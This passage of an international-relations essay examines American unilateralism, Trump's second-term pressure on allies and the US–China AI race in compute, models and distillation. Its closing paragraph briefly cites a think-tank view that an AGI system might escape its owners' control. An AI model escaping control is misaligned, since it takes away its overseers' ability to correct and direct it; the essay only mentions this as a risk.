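Working with others also has drawbacks, which critics of unilateralism often left out. American officials thought that having to coordinate with NATO had made the Kosovo campaign less effective. Largely for that reason, they turned down nearly all the military help NATO countries offered for the war in Afghanistan in 2001. Brooks and Wohlforth found no good estimate of how these drawbacks compared with the benefits of cooperation. Scholars who stressed the benefits mostly wrote about economics, while those who stressed the drawbacks mostly wrote about war.

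Some of George W. Bush's supporters believed that unilateralism would itself produce cooperation. The columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that the elder Bush had created the 1991 coalition by making it clear that he would fight alone if necessary, since nobody wanted to be left behind. The younger Bush showed the same determination in 2003 and got far less support. To explain the difference, Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that a threat to go ahead alone may attract partners only when the leader already has a reputation for working through institutions, a point that helps their opponents. If so, the threat will stop working for a leader that goes ahead alone too often.

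### Objections to the war and objections to the method

If a leading state's legitimacy depends on other states, as Finnemore argues, acting alone should harm that state even when the action succeeds. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that every leading state needs legitimacy, but reply that critics confused objections to how the United States made a decision with objections to what it decided. If Bush had cut greenhouse gas emissions or increased aid to poor countries without consulting anyone, they suggest, few people would have complained about unilateralism.

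Kosovo partly supports the view that governments object to the policy rather than to the lack of consent. France and Germany took part when NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation, so they evidently minded the missing vote less when they agreed with the war. However, all of NATO had approved the campaign, so it was unilateral only for countries outside the alliance. Schröder's opposition to the Iraq war is clearer evidence, because no procedure would have changed it.

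For other governments, the two complaints were harder to separate. Few of them could judge the American intelligence on Iraq, and the Security Council's refusal to approve the war after months of inspections gave them a reason to think the case for it was weak. Paul reports that the lack of UN approval led many potential allies to withhold troops. Some of them may have objected to the procedure mainly because it suggested that the case for war was weak.

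Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that a leader can limit the damage, for instance by consulting allies even when it has already made up its mind. The Bush administration's senior officials travelled abroad to consult key allies less than those of the previous several administrations. In 2002 the administration announced a doctrine of preventive war, under which it might attack a state before that state became an immediate threat. A French diplomat recalled that his government learned of the doctrine by downloading it from the White House website. In earlier years, he said, American officials would have come to Paris for long discussions, even though everyone knew the discussions would change nothing. He thought the doctrine had much to recommend it, so at least some of the resentment was about not being consulted.

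A more ambitious claim is that acting alone can create new rules that others come to accept. Brooks and Wohlforth cite Lloyd Gruber, who showed that a powerful state can sometimes go ahead with an arrangement that others dislike and leave them to choose between joining and staying out. Their own example is the Bush administration's decision in September 2001 to seek Resolution 1373 from the Security Council rather than authorisation to invade Afghanistan. The resolution obliged every state to cut off terrorists' money and deny them shelter. Brooks and Wohlforth read it as also endorsing a general right to use force against states that harbour terrorists, which is worth most to a country that can strike almost anywhere.

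The example is weaker than they make it sound. Resolution 1373 reaffirms the right of self-defence, but it does not declare that harbouring terrorists makes a state a lawful target. The Council also passed it unanimously, when sympathy for the United States was great. It therefore better supports the claim that a leader can win consent to new rules than the claim that a leader can do without consent. The doctrine of preventive war is a closer test of the second claim, because Washington announced it with hardly any consultation. Paul reports that Germany and many other European states found the case for it unconvincing.

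### Where the costs fell

The war's unpopularity abroad was linked to how much help the United States received. Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi compared opinion surveys from 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003. They found that public opinion of American foreign policy had a large effect on whether governments committed troops to Iraq, even after accounting for American hard power. It had only a small effect on votes in the UN General Assembly and on policy towards the International Criminal Court. They attribute the difference to how much attention the public pays to each issue.

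Schröder could win votes by opposing the invasion of Iraq because so many Germans disliked it. Brooks and Wohlforth treat his search for votes as a domestic motive, separate from any reaction to American power, but that category is less reassuring than it first appears. Elections are one way the leading state's unpopular decisions can lose it foreign support, even if no foreign government is trying to balance against it.

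The United States became unpopular at the United Nations before Bush, however. In an earlier study of General Assembly votes, Voeten found that the gap between the United States and the rest of the world had been widening steadily since the early 1990s, which makes it harder to blame the gap on one president's style. Governments can evidently vote against Washington for years without forming an alliance against it.

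No such alliance formed over Iraq either, as Wohlforth's idea of a unipolar threshold implies. Even Germany, which opposed the invasion, let American forces use its bases and airspace throughout. Iraq is therefore good evidence against the prediction that unilateralism soon leads to a counter-alliance. It is much weaker evidence that unilateralism does the leading state no harm, because the United States went without money and troops that other states might have contributed, and even the offer of a large aid package did not secure the route through Turkey.

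These losses mattered little during the invasion. American and British forces reached Baghdad within three weeks without a northern front, French soldiers or German money. The losses mattered more during the occupation, which needed large numbers of troops for years. In July 2003 India turned down an American request for about 17,000 soldiers, saying it would consider sending them under an explicit UN mandate. The Security Council authorised a multinational force that October and India still sent nobody, so the missing mandate may have been partly an excuse for staying out of an unpopular war.

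## What happened when the United States kept its power and dropped the restraint?

George W. Bush often overrode his allies' objections, but he aimed his threats at other countries. Donald Trump, who began his second term in January 2025, threatened the allies themselves. American strength changed little. The German broadcaster DW reports that the United States spent $838 billion on defence in 2025, slightly less than in 2024 but much more than the rest of NATO combined. Trump's second term is therefore the closest thing to a test of what happens when the leading state keeps its power and drops its restraint.

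Trump began with tariffs, which he imposed or threatened to impose on nearly every American ally, often to get something unrelated to trade. *The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt, 2026) gives the example of a 40 percent tariff on Brazil in July 2025, which Trump hoped would make its government pardon Jair Bolsonaro, a former president and Trump ally. That December, the White House published a new National Security Strategy, which said the United States would stop "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" and warned that Europe faced "civilizational erasure" (Bloomberg Law, *Trump's New Security Strategy Rages at Allies Instead of US Foes*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that the strategy was mild about China and Russia and harshest about European elites.

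In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Trump also renewed his demand for Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally, and threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed him. The same month he ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). The 66 include the UN climate convention (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

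### Predatory hegemony

Walt calls this policy "predatory hegemony". All great powers try to get the better of their rivals, he writes, but a predatory hegemon does the same to its allies, and it cares more about coming out ahead of them than about how much it gains. In an invented example, one trade deal would give the United States 5 and an ally 8, while another would give the United States 3 and leave the ally 1 worse off. A predatory hegemon would choose the second deal, even though it would gain 2 less than under the first, which a benign hegemon would choose. Walt adds that a predatory hegemon demands public shows of deference because they make it look too strong to resist.

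He expects the policy to fail for several reasons. One concerns Trump's repeated threats to withdraw military protection unless allies make economic concessions. Allies will stop believing the threats if Trump never carries them out, and will have no protection left to lose if he does. This argument is too simple, because Washington could withdraw some of its troops from one country to frighten the others. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which keeps that option open.

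Walt is more convincing about enforcement. A state that replaces common rules with separate one-sided deals has to watch dozens of partners, each of which would gain by cheating. China never bought all the American goods it promised to buy in a 2020 agreement, and the administration opened an investigation only in October 2025. Ikenberry had already given this burden of watching and punishing partners as one reason a leader would prefer agreed rules.

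Voters were another difficulty, because a leader could win votes at home by resisting Washington, as in Germany in 2002. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, won the April 2025 election partly by campaigning against Trump, and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, became more popular when he defied Trump.

Even so, Walt doesn't expect "a vast countervailing coalition" against the United States, which he considers too strong and too well placed. He expects it to become poorer and less influential, perhaps slowly at first and then quickly. His forecast has no date, so it is as hard to refute as Waltz's was.

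### Who gave way

For most of 2025 events favoured the material explanation. Governments that couldn't win a contest with the United States sought the best terms they could get, much as Wohlforth's argument had implied. In July the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal, hoping to keep Trump's support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea obtained lower tariffs by promising to invest in the United States. Many leaders tried flattery. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, told Trump that he deserved all the praise for allies' higher defence spending, though they had begun much of it before his re-election. The South Korean president gave him a large gold crown. When the government of Ontario broadcast an advertisement against the tariffs, Trump raised Canada's rate by ten points, and Carney apologised.

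| Government | American pressure | What it needed from Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tariffs | Support for Ukraine | Accepted a one-sided deal |
| Japan, South Korea | Tariffs | Military protection | Promised investment |
| Canada | Tariffs, talk of making it the 51st state | Its main export market | Apologised for the advertisement, but sought other partners |
| India | Tariffs of up to 50 percent | Trade, but little protection | Prime minister met the Chinese and Russian leaders in China |
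| Brazil | 40 percent tariff | Trade, but little protection | Did not pardon Bolsonaro |
| China | Trade war | Trade | Trump suspended the trade war |

The governments that relied on American soldiers generally met American demands, while those that didn't could refuse. Pressure worked least well on China, which controls the market for the refined rare earths that American manufacturers need. The old allies had the most reason to feel betrayed, so they should have reacted most strongly if loss of legitimacy had been the main influence on behaviour, but most of them gave way.

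But the concessions may be smaller than they look. Japan and South Korea will spread their investments over many years and may never complete them. The European Union soon signed trade agreements with other partners. Governments that comply out of fear tend to do as little as they can, so the value of these deals will depend on how much of the promised money arrives.

### Canada takes down the sign

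Canada fits the material explanation least well. It gets almost three-quarters of its export earnings from the United States, according to Sahay (2026) in *Canada's new non-alignment*. Few countries had more to lose by offending Washington, yet Carney became the best-known critic of American conduct among allied leaders.

In *Davos 2026*, a speech given on 20 January, Carney (2026) borrowed a story from the Czech dissident Václav Havel. A greengrocer under communism puts a party slogan in his window to stay out of trouble, though nobody believes it. The system lasts as long as every shopkeeper does the same. Carney said countries like his had treated the "rules-based order" similarly. They knew the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, but kept quiet because American power also provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He said "this bargain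 no longer works" and that it was time to take the sign down.

That is almost exactly how Farrell and Finnemore had explained why allies overlooked American hypocrisy. It also counts against the view that the order rested on belief, because a close ally's prime minister was describing a useful fiction. He was speaking after the event and had reasons to sound unsentimental, so he may have understated how much Canadians had once believed. But he told the middle powers that legitimacy and rules would keep their force if countries used them together, and warned that a country negotiating alone with a hegemon does so from weakness.

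Carney said that Canada had signed 12 trade and security agreements on four continents in six months and had formed new partnerships with China and Qatar. It had also agreed to join SAFE, the European Union's €150 billion fund for defence purchases. These moves are hard to explain as a response to China, since they include a partnership with it, and Russia doesn't explain the search for new export markets. Carney also stated his motive openly, saying that countries can take a stand on principle only if they are less vulnerable to retaliation. Canada therefore comes closer to meeting Brooks and Wohlforth's strict standard for soft balancing than any country did over Iraq.

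Canada still depends heavily on the United States. Carney wants to double exports to other countries within ten years. If he succeeds and sales to the United States stay level, the American share of exports will fall from about 75 percent to 60. About three-quarters of Canada's defence spending was also going to the United States in June 2025, according to Euronews (2025). *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (Rao, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Carney was open to trade talks with Washington but still wanted to diversify. On 30 October he and European leaders announced an "alliance for the future" in Montreal, and CTV News' *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership* (2026) describes talks on a new status for Canada within the union. The quarrel with Washington continued, and at the start of December the Pentagon was accusing Canada of "defense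 shortfalls", according to *Canada and the Pentagon are at odds over military reliance* (Klawans, 2026).

Other new agreements are harder to interpret, because American pressure probably helped finish some of them but didn't start them all. The European Union signed an agreement with Mercosur, a South American trading bloc, in January 2026, but the two sides had finished negotiating it in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. China, Japan and South Korea held their first trade negotiations in five years in March 2025, before most of the new tariffs.

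### Spending against Russia, or without America

European rearmament looks at first like the strongest sign of resistance. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports NATO's estimate that the European allies and Canada will spend about $634 billion in 2026, or 2.53 percent of their output, against $850 billion for the United States. Their share of the alliance's total spending has risen from 30.3 percent in 2021 to 42.7 percent, and if the trend continues they could overtake the United States by about 2030.

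The timing points mainly to Russia. By CSIS's figures, these countries raised their defence spending by 33 percent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and by 54 percent between 2022 and 2025. That is less than 4 percent a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and about 15 percent a year after it. DW reports increases of more than 19 percent in both 2024 and 2025, so spending was already rising as fast in Joe Biden's last year as in Trump's first. (Some governments may have been preparing for Trump's return, but they could not have known in advance that he would win.)

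Geography also suggests that European countries are rearming more from fear of Russia than from distrust of Washington. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which all border Russia, will spend between 4.7 and 5.3 percent of their output on core defence in 2026. Spain, which is far from Russia and on bad terms with Trump, has rejected NATO's new target of 5 percent by 2035. If distrust were the main cause, Spain should be among the countries arming fastest.

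Trump had also demanded the higher spending himself, so a government can use the same money to please him, deter Russia and prepare to manage without the United States. Where the money goes is a better guide to its motives. Canada's entry into SAFE suggests that it wants to depend less on American suppliers. But at their Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies announced joint purchases from the American company Northrop Grumman as well as from Airbus and Saab. Europeans had also cancelled the Future Combat Air System, a joint project to build a new fighter.

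The war against Iran is better evidence of a reaction to Washington. *How is 'predatory hegemony' bringing US itself internal and external crises?* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, collects Western reports of allies' refusals. Germany declined to help secure the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil tanker route, and Spain would not let American forces use its bases against Iran, although Trump threatened to cut off trade. Trump complained in March that NATO countries had done "absolutely nothing" to help (Al-Monitor, 2026). In 2003, even Germany had kept its bases open during the Iraq war, which it opposed, and Spain had been one of the invasion's sponsors. But the German government was fairly supportive of the Iran war at first and changed its position as the war damaged Germany's economy, so it seems to have objected more to the war's costs than to American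 leadership.

The article also matters because China's complaints about American double standards used to be easy to dismiss, but Chinese newspapers can now quote a Harvard professor and several allied governments saying much the same.

### What foreign publics thought

Opinion surveys show the clearest response to American conduct. Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (2026) draws on interviews with 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the median country, 23 percent had confidence in Trump's handling of world affairs and 37 percent had a favourable view of the United States. The share of Canadians who called the United States a reliable partner fell from 83 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2026.

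Pew also asked whether the United States considers the interests of countries like the respondent's own, which is close to asking whether it shows restraint. The share of Germans who thought so fell from 60 percent in 2023 to 23 percent in 2026. Between 2002 and 2007, the years around the invasion of Iraq, it had ranged from 27 to 53 percent. In 2026, the share was 10 percent in France and 8 percent in Sweden.

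These changes are hard to attribute to Russia and China. Fear of Russia should have made Poles value American protection more, yet the share of Poles who thought the United States contributed to world peace fell by at least 30 points in three years. Some of the decline reflects the Iran war. Pew's analysis suggests that opinion worsened in some countries as the fighting continued, so the surveys do not isolate the effect of how Washington treated its allies.

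The survey also gives some evidence against Wohlforth's suggestion that obvious dominance makes leadership easier to accept. Majorities in 18 countries considered Trump a strong leader in Pew's 2025 survey, according to the American television station KPAX, but people in most countries also called him arrogant and dangerous. The question was about Trump rather than the United States, but these respondents evidently recognised strength without approving of how he used it.

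Opinion abroad can recover. In France, Germany, Spain and Britain, Trump's ratings were similar to or somewhat higher than George W. Bush's at the end of Bush's presidency, and Barack Obama's were much higher soon afterwards. These countries' governments may be slower to forget, since Trump has already returned to office once.

### An order abandoned by choice?

In *America vs. the World*, the historian Robert Kagan (2026) argues that the American order ended because Washington no longer wanted to lead it, though it still had the means to. In his account, allies bet after 1945 that the United States would defend them and that it would not use its strength to enrich itself at their expense. Other states accepted American power because Washington did not act only from narrow self-interest. Now that both bets look bad, he expects Germany, Japan and others to rearm and become independent great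 powers, and thinks Poland is likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Kagan's two bets show a flaw in the test. It would be clean only if Trump had dropped the restraint and kept up the protection, but he cast doubt on the protection as well. His administration told Europeans to be ready to take over their own defence by 2027, and he suggested that Japan and South Korea should pay for protection. An ally that arms because it expects to be left alone with Russia is losing a benefit, so Wohlforth too would expect it to look elsewhere.

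Kagan's forecast is also far from coming true. Most NATO members planned to spend between 2 and 3 percent of their output on core defence in 2026, below the alliance's 2035 target of 3.5 percent. Countries that expected to face Russia and a hostile United States alone would probably be spending much more.

Ikenberry is less gloomy. In an interview with Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he said a collapse had become more likely but that institutions are "very hard to kill". The United States can't formally leave NATO without an act of Congress. Other bodies it does leave may shrink or come under more Chinese influence, but countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia have their own reasons to keep them running, and a later American government could rejoin.

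This fits his older claim that institutions can outlast the power that created them, but formal survival is a low standard. NATO deters attack only if Russia believes American forces would fight, and Congress can't create that belief by passing a law. In *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?*, Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026) expect something between collapse and recovery, with overlapping regional orders around weakened universal institutions. They think this will become harder to reverse the longer it lasts.

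Ikenberry also conceded that other countries will keep worrying that a president like Trump could return. He wants Congress to take back control of tariffs and security policy from the president, so that American promises are more credible. In earlier work, he had argued that open democratic politics made them so. He now thinks a polarised democracy has trouble making credible promises, because the party that keeps them may be in office for only four or eight years.

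### Is there still only one great power?

All of this is harder to interpret because the world may no longer be as unipolar as it was in 2003. Walt calls the present distribution of power "lopsided multipolarity" and regards China as an economic and military peer of the United States. China's economy is smaller at market exchange rates but larger after adjusting for prices, and its share of world goods exports is about 15 percent, against 8 percent for the United States.

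Paul du Quenoy, the president of a conservative institute in Florida, disagrees. In *The Myth of the Multipolar World* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), he argues that writers have predicted new poles since the 1980s and none has appeared. Japan stagnated, the European Union can't act as one, and Russia could not save its friends in Syria, Iran and Venezuela from defeat or American attack. China, in his view, has slowed down and never built the forces to protect its interests abroad.

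He is right that long-standing predictions of American decline have a poor record, and his point about distant military power is strong. But he judges China by whether it could replace the United States, a higher standard than being a great power. China can also resist American pressure without meeting either standard, as Trump's retreat from the trade war showed. Ikenberry and colleagues' definition requires a pole to excel in every component of power. China clearly excels in population, industry and technology, but less clearly in its ability to fight far from home, so whether it counts as a pole depends on how much weight that ability deserves.

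If China has become a second pole, Wohlforth's argument that states won't balance no longer applies, and the resistance of 2026 is not evidence against it. India and Canada could turn to Beijing for trade in a way that no country could in 2003. But China was almost as strong in 2024, when Canada was not seeking a place in the European Union. That was also before December 2025, when, Walt notes, Danish military intelligence warned that Washington might use force against an ally.

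## Which foundation would an AI lead supply?

If China has become a second great power, or nearly one, a large enough lead in AI might make the United States the only superpower again. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls this breakaway dominance the default, though often unstated, ambition of many American leaders. So far AI has added more to American strength than to American legitimacy, and the added strength is uneven.

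### Where the American lead stands

A national lead in AI consists of better models, more computing power (compute) to train and run them, and wider use of AI by businesses and armed forces.

The American lead is largest in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports from an American research group, estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. China also relies on American chips smuggled in despite US export controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, but the actual number of these chips could be less than half or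 more than double the number Epoch assumed.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to state because it changed so much during 2026. Since 2023 an American model has always led Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Chinese models four to 14 months behind, and seven on average. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in April the US government's AI testing centre put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. The gap then seemed to narrow. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed by 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot, beat the top American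 models at one kind of programming test. By October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

Two months later the gap looked wide again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that in the December rankings by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one, MiniMax-M4, scored 47. American companies held all top ten places. In January the gap had been only 4 points. Part of the jump came from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that a model must complete by itself. But the best American score had also risen by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score had risen by 1.

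These figures conflict less than they seem to. A model can do well on familiar tests and worse elsewhere. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". If models improve by 1 point a month, a country eight months behind trails by 8 points. If the pace rises to 3 points a month, a country only five months behind trails by 15. China could therefore reduce its lag in months while falling further behind in capability.

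The American lead is least clear in the use of AI. Huxiu says Chinese companies lead in video generation, in small models that run on people's own devices, and in industrial and consumer applications. Both countries' armed forces are adopting AI quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a platform that offers commercial AI models to its 3 million staff, according to Chatham House, a British think tank. The Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Experience may matter as much as access to the best model. Chatham House cites reports that Ukrainian AI and drone systems routinely outperform those of Western companies, although Ukraine has no frontier model of its own.

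### Wohlforth's five features, applied to AI

Wohlforth thought the American lead of 2002 discouraged balancing because it was large, comprehensive and already in place, and because the United States was far away from the other powers, which worried more about one another than about it.

The US lead in AI compute is now large enough to satisfy him, and its size strengthens the material case. In 2002 the other major powers could in principle still have matched the United States in output. The United States now has 72 percent of the world's AI compute, more than two and a half times as much as everyone else combined, so no coalition could catch up by pooling the compute it already has.

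Compute does not by itself make a country powerful, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, considers a world in which one country has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. It concludes that the country would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to find valuable tasks that its AI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

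The compute also belongs to private companies rather than the American government. Epoch estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Wohlforth could count an aircraft carrier as American power because the government didn't need the shipbuilder's approval to use it.

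AI weakens the material case on completeness. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the competition is splitting into several contests over the best models, compute, whose technology other countries adopt, and robots, factories and weapons. Winning one doesn't guarantee winning another. Anthropic concedes that China has cheap energy, plenty of data and world-class researchers, and Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers.

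An incomplete lead also makes it harder for the leader to win acceptance, if Wohlforth is right that states emphasise whatever they do best. China's "AI+" policy promotes the use of AI throughout the economy, and Segal reports that middle powers hope using AI will matter as much as inventing it. These governments have an interest in believing this, but they may be right.

The American lead also relies on other countries' factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Anthropic lists firms in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands among the suppliers of technology the chips require. These countries strengthen the American lead while they cooperate, and China is more vulnerable than the United States to a break in chip supplies. But the lead depends partly on their willingness to supply the United States and to help keep advanced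 equipment from China, just as the military lead of the 1990s depended partly on allies' choices.

America's current AI lead is part of the existing order. American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a country that wants an alternative has to build it at great expense. That favours the leader, as Wohlforth would expect. But the decisive lead that some Americans want doesn't exist yet. Anthropic writes of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and access to models. Pursuing that lead would be what Monteiro calls offensive dominance, which gives the losers a reason to resist. AI therefore strengthens this part of the material case only while the leader is content with roughly the lead it has.

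Distance was already the least convincing item on Wohlforth's list, and AI makes it less reassuring because AI can be used to attack through networks. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws on its own and chain them together. A state with such a model could attack a power grid across an ocean as easily as one next door. It couldn't occupy the country that way, so distance still offers some protection against conquest.

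The other powers still have reason to worry about one another. Japan and India remain China's neighbours, and a Chinese army with better AI gives them more to fear. But with AI, the early steps towards depending less on the United States provoke much less rivalry than rearmament does. Japanese rearmament would alarm China, whereas a data centre serving Japanese hospitals and ministries is no threat in itself, though neighbours might worry that the same computers could serve the armed forces. On this point AI slightly weakens the material case.

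### What could make the lead grow

A lead this uneven would become decisive only if it compounded. More compute lets a company run more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If the resulting models can do research themselves, they speed up the next round. Better models also bring in more revenue, which companies spend on compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

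AI already does a good deal of AI research. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent. At OpenAI, the average researcher's AI agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 working days each day, up from half a day. These figures are better evidence of how much the companies use AI than of how much faster they make progress. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on in a February 2026 risk report, objecting that the sample was small and that people are poor at answering such questions accurately. But METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up, and its researchers have elsewhere called it plausible that AI more than doubles what Anthropic's researchers achieve.

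Faster research doesn't necessarily put a rival further behind in time. Suppose two countries each gain 1 point of capability a month and the follower is six months behind. When the leader reaches the level at which AI doubles the speed of research, it starts gaining 2 points a month. Six months later the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too. Whether it stays six months behind after that depends on how well it can use the same technique.

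| After the follower also speeds up | Gap in capability | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| Follower gains 2 points a month | Stays at 12 points | Stays at six months |
| Follower gains 1.5 points a month | Grows by half a point a month | Grows steadily |

In both cases the gap in capability has already doubled, from 6 points to 12. It keeps growing only if the follower gets less from AI research than the leader does, and a shortage of compute would cause that. The American advantage in chips is therefore the best reason to expect the lead in models to last, better than the models' current scores.

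### What could wear it away

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. Since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the programming and office tasks that earn Anthropic its money. If customers decide that a free model is good enough, American companies will have less to spend on compute. But the supply of these models may not last, since Anthropic observes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models to themselves.

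Falling prices have helped both the United States and China. In July 2026, China's Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than an American model that it outranked. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol was both better and cheaper than the Chinese GLM-5.4, scoring 57 on the Artificial Analysis test at about $1 a task, compared with 42 at about $5. Cheap models still give countries capabilities they could never have built themselves, which narrows the leader's advantage, but by the end of the year those countries had less reason to buy Chinese models.

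Rivals can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have set up thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such outputs and that distillation is one of the main reasons they have kept up. Anthropic is harmed by the practice and competes with the companies it accuses, so it has reasons to stress distillation, but others take a similar view. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was partly distilled, and tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, single out distillation as a plausibly significant and fixable source of Chinese capability.

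Some of China's AI capability comes from its own chips, talent and data, and some derives from the United States, including through smuggled chips and help from American models. The distinction affects how much copying can erode a lead. Copying lets a follower stay close, but it can't carry the follower far past the model it copies, and it becomes harder if the leader restricts access. Such limits may already be affecting Chinese companies. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that they could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Cutting off a few of the Chinese companies would leave many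 others.

American policy can also erode the lead. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Kahl warned that such sales would help Chinese companies spread slightly less advanced but cheaper technology around the world.

### Decisive advantage, parity or neither

Forecasts of the balance of power in AI differ mainly because forecasters make different assumptions about the technology. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman reduce these to three questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The first is whether AI will level off or accelerate towards superintelligence, which would far outpace humans and improve itself. The second is whether breakthroughs will be hard to copy. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption.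 The possible answers combine into eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman want policies that would hold up in most of them.

The United States gets what they call a "unipolar AI moment" if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China isn't racing. If copying is easy, the moment is fleeting. Even in the favourable case, they expect China to start racing as soon as the United States succeeds. (That only one or two worlds in eight look like this says nothing about how likely they are.)

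People who expect a decisive advantage generally assume that AI progress will accelerate and be hard to copy. By Kahl's account, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 took this view and promised overwhelming economic and military benefits to whichever country achieved dominance. Segal explains how a country could gain such an advantage, though he doesn't predict that one will. If the best models keep requiring enormous amounts of money and compute, and can help build their successors, middle powers will never catch up.

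*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, includes this possibility among its eight scenarios as "The New '90s". One actor develops AGI centrally, and the United States gains power from it. In another scenario, development is equally centralised but China gains the advantage. Conditions that would make an American lead decisive would also make losing it disastrous. Pavel and colleagues chose the scenarios for the size of their effects and don't claim that any is the most likely.

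Kahl expects something closer to parity, which he calls an asymmetric form of bipolarity. The United States would lead in the most advanced AI services, while China would gain ground in cheap models and in AI for machines and factories. Drexel also thinks a hegemonic lead is unlikely. He points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, that Chinese models trail by months, and that even many optimistic researchers have come to doubt a sudden takeoff.

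Events since then have weakened Drexel's argument more than Kahl's. Drexel wrote in June 2026, when the measured gap was at a record low, and it has since widened. By 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer were citing recent assessments that powerful AI might arrive sooner than people had thought. Kahl's forecast depends less on the gap between the best models, because he already gave the United States a clear edge there. His forecast fits the evidence of late 2026 fairly well, except that Chinese models have lost much of their price advantage.

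CNAS asks how AGI would change national power, without choosing a forecast. AGI could boost growth, give a government more influence over information or create new weapons. It could also weaken the country that has it, if the system escapes control or upsets domestic politics. CNAS adds that AGI may arrive gradually, with no one able to observe it. Governments might then disagree about who was ahead, much as Wohlforth and Fiammenghi disagree about Napoleon.

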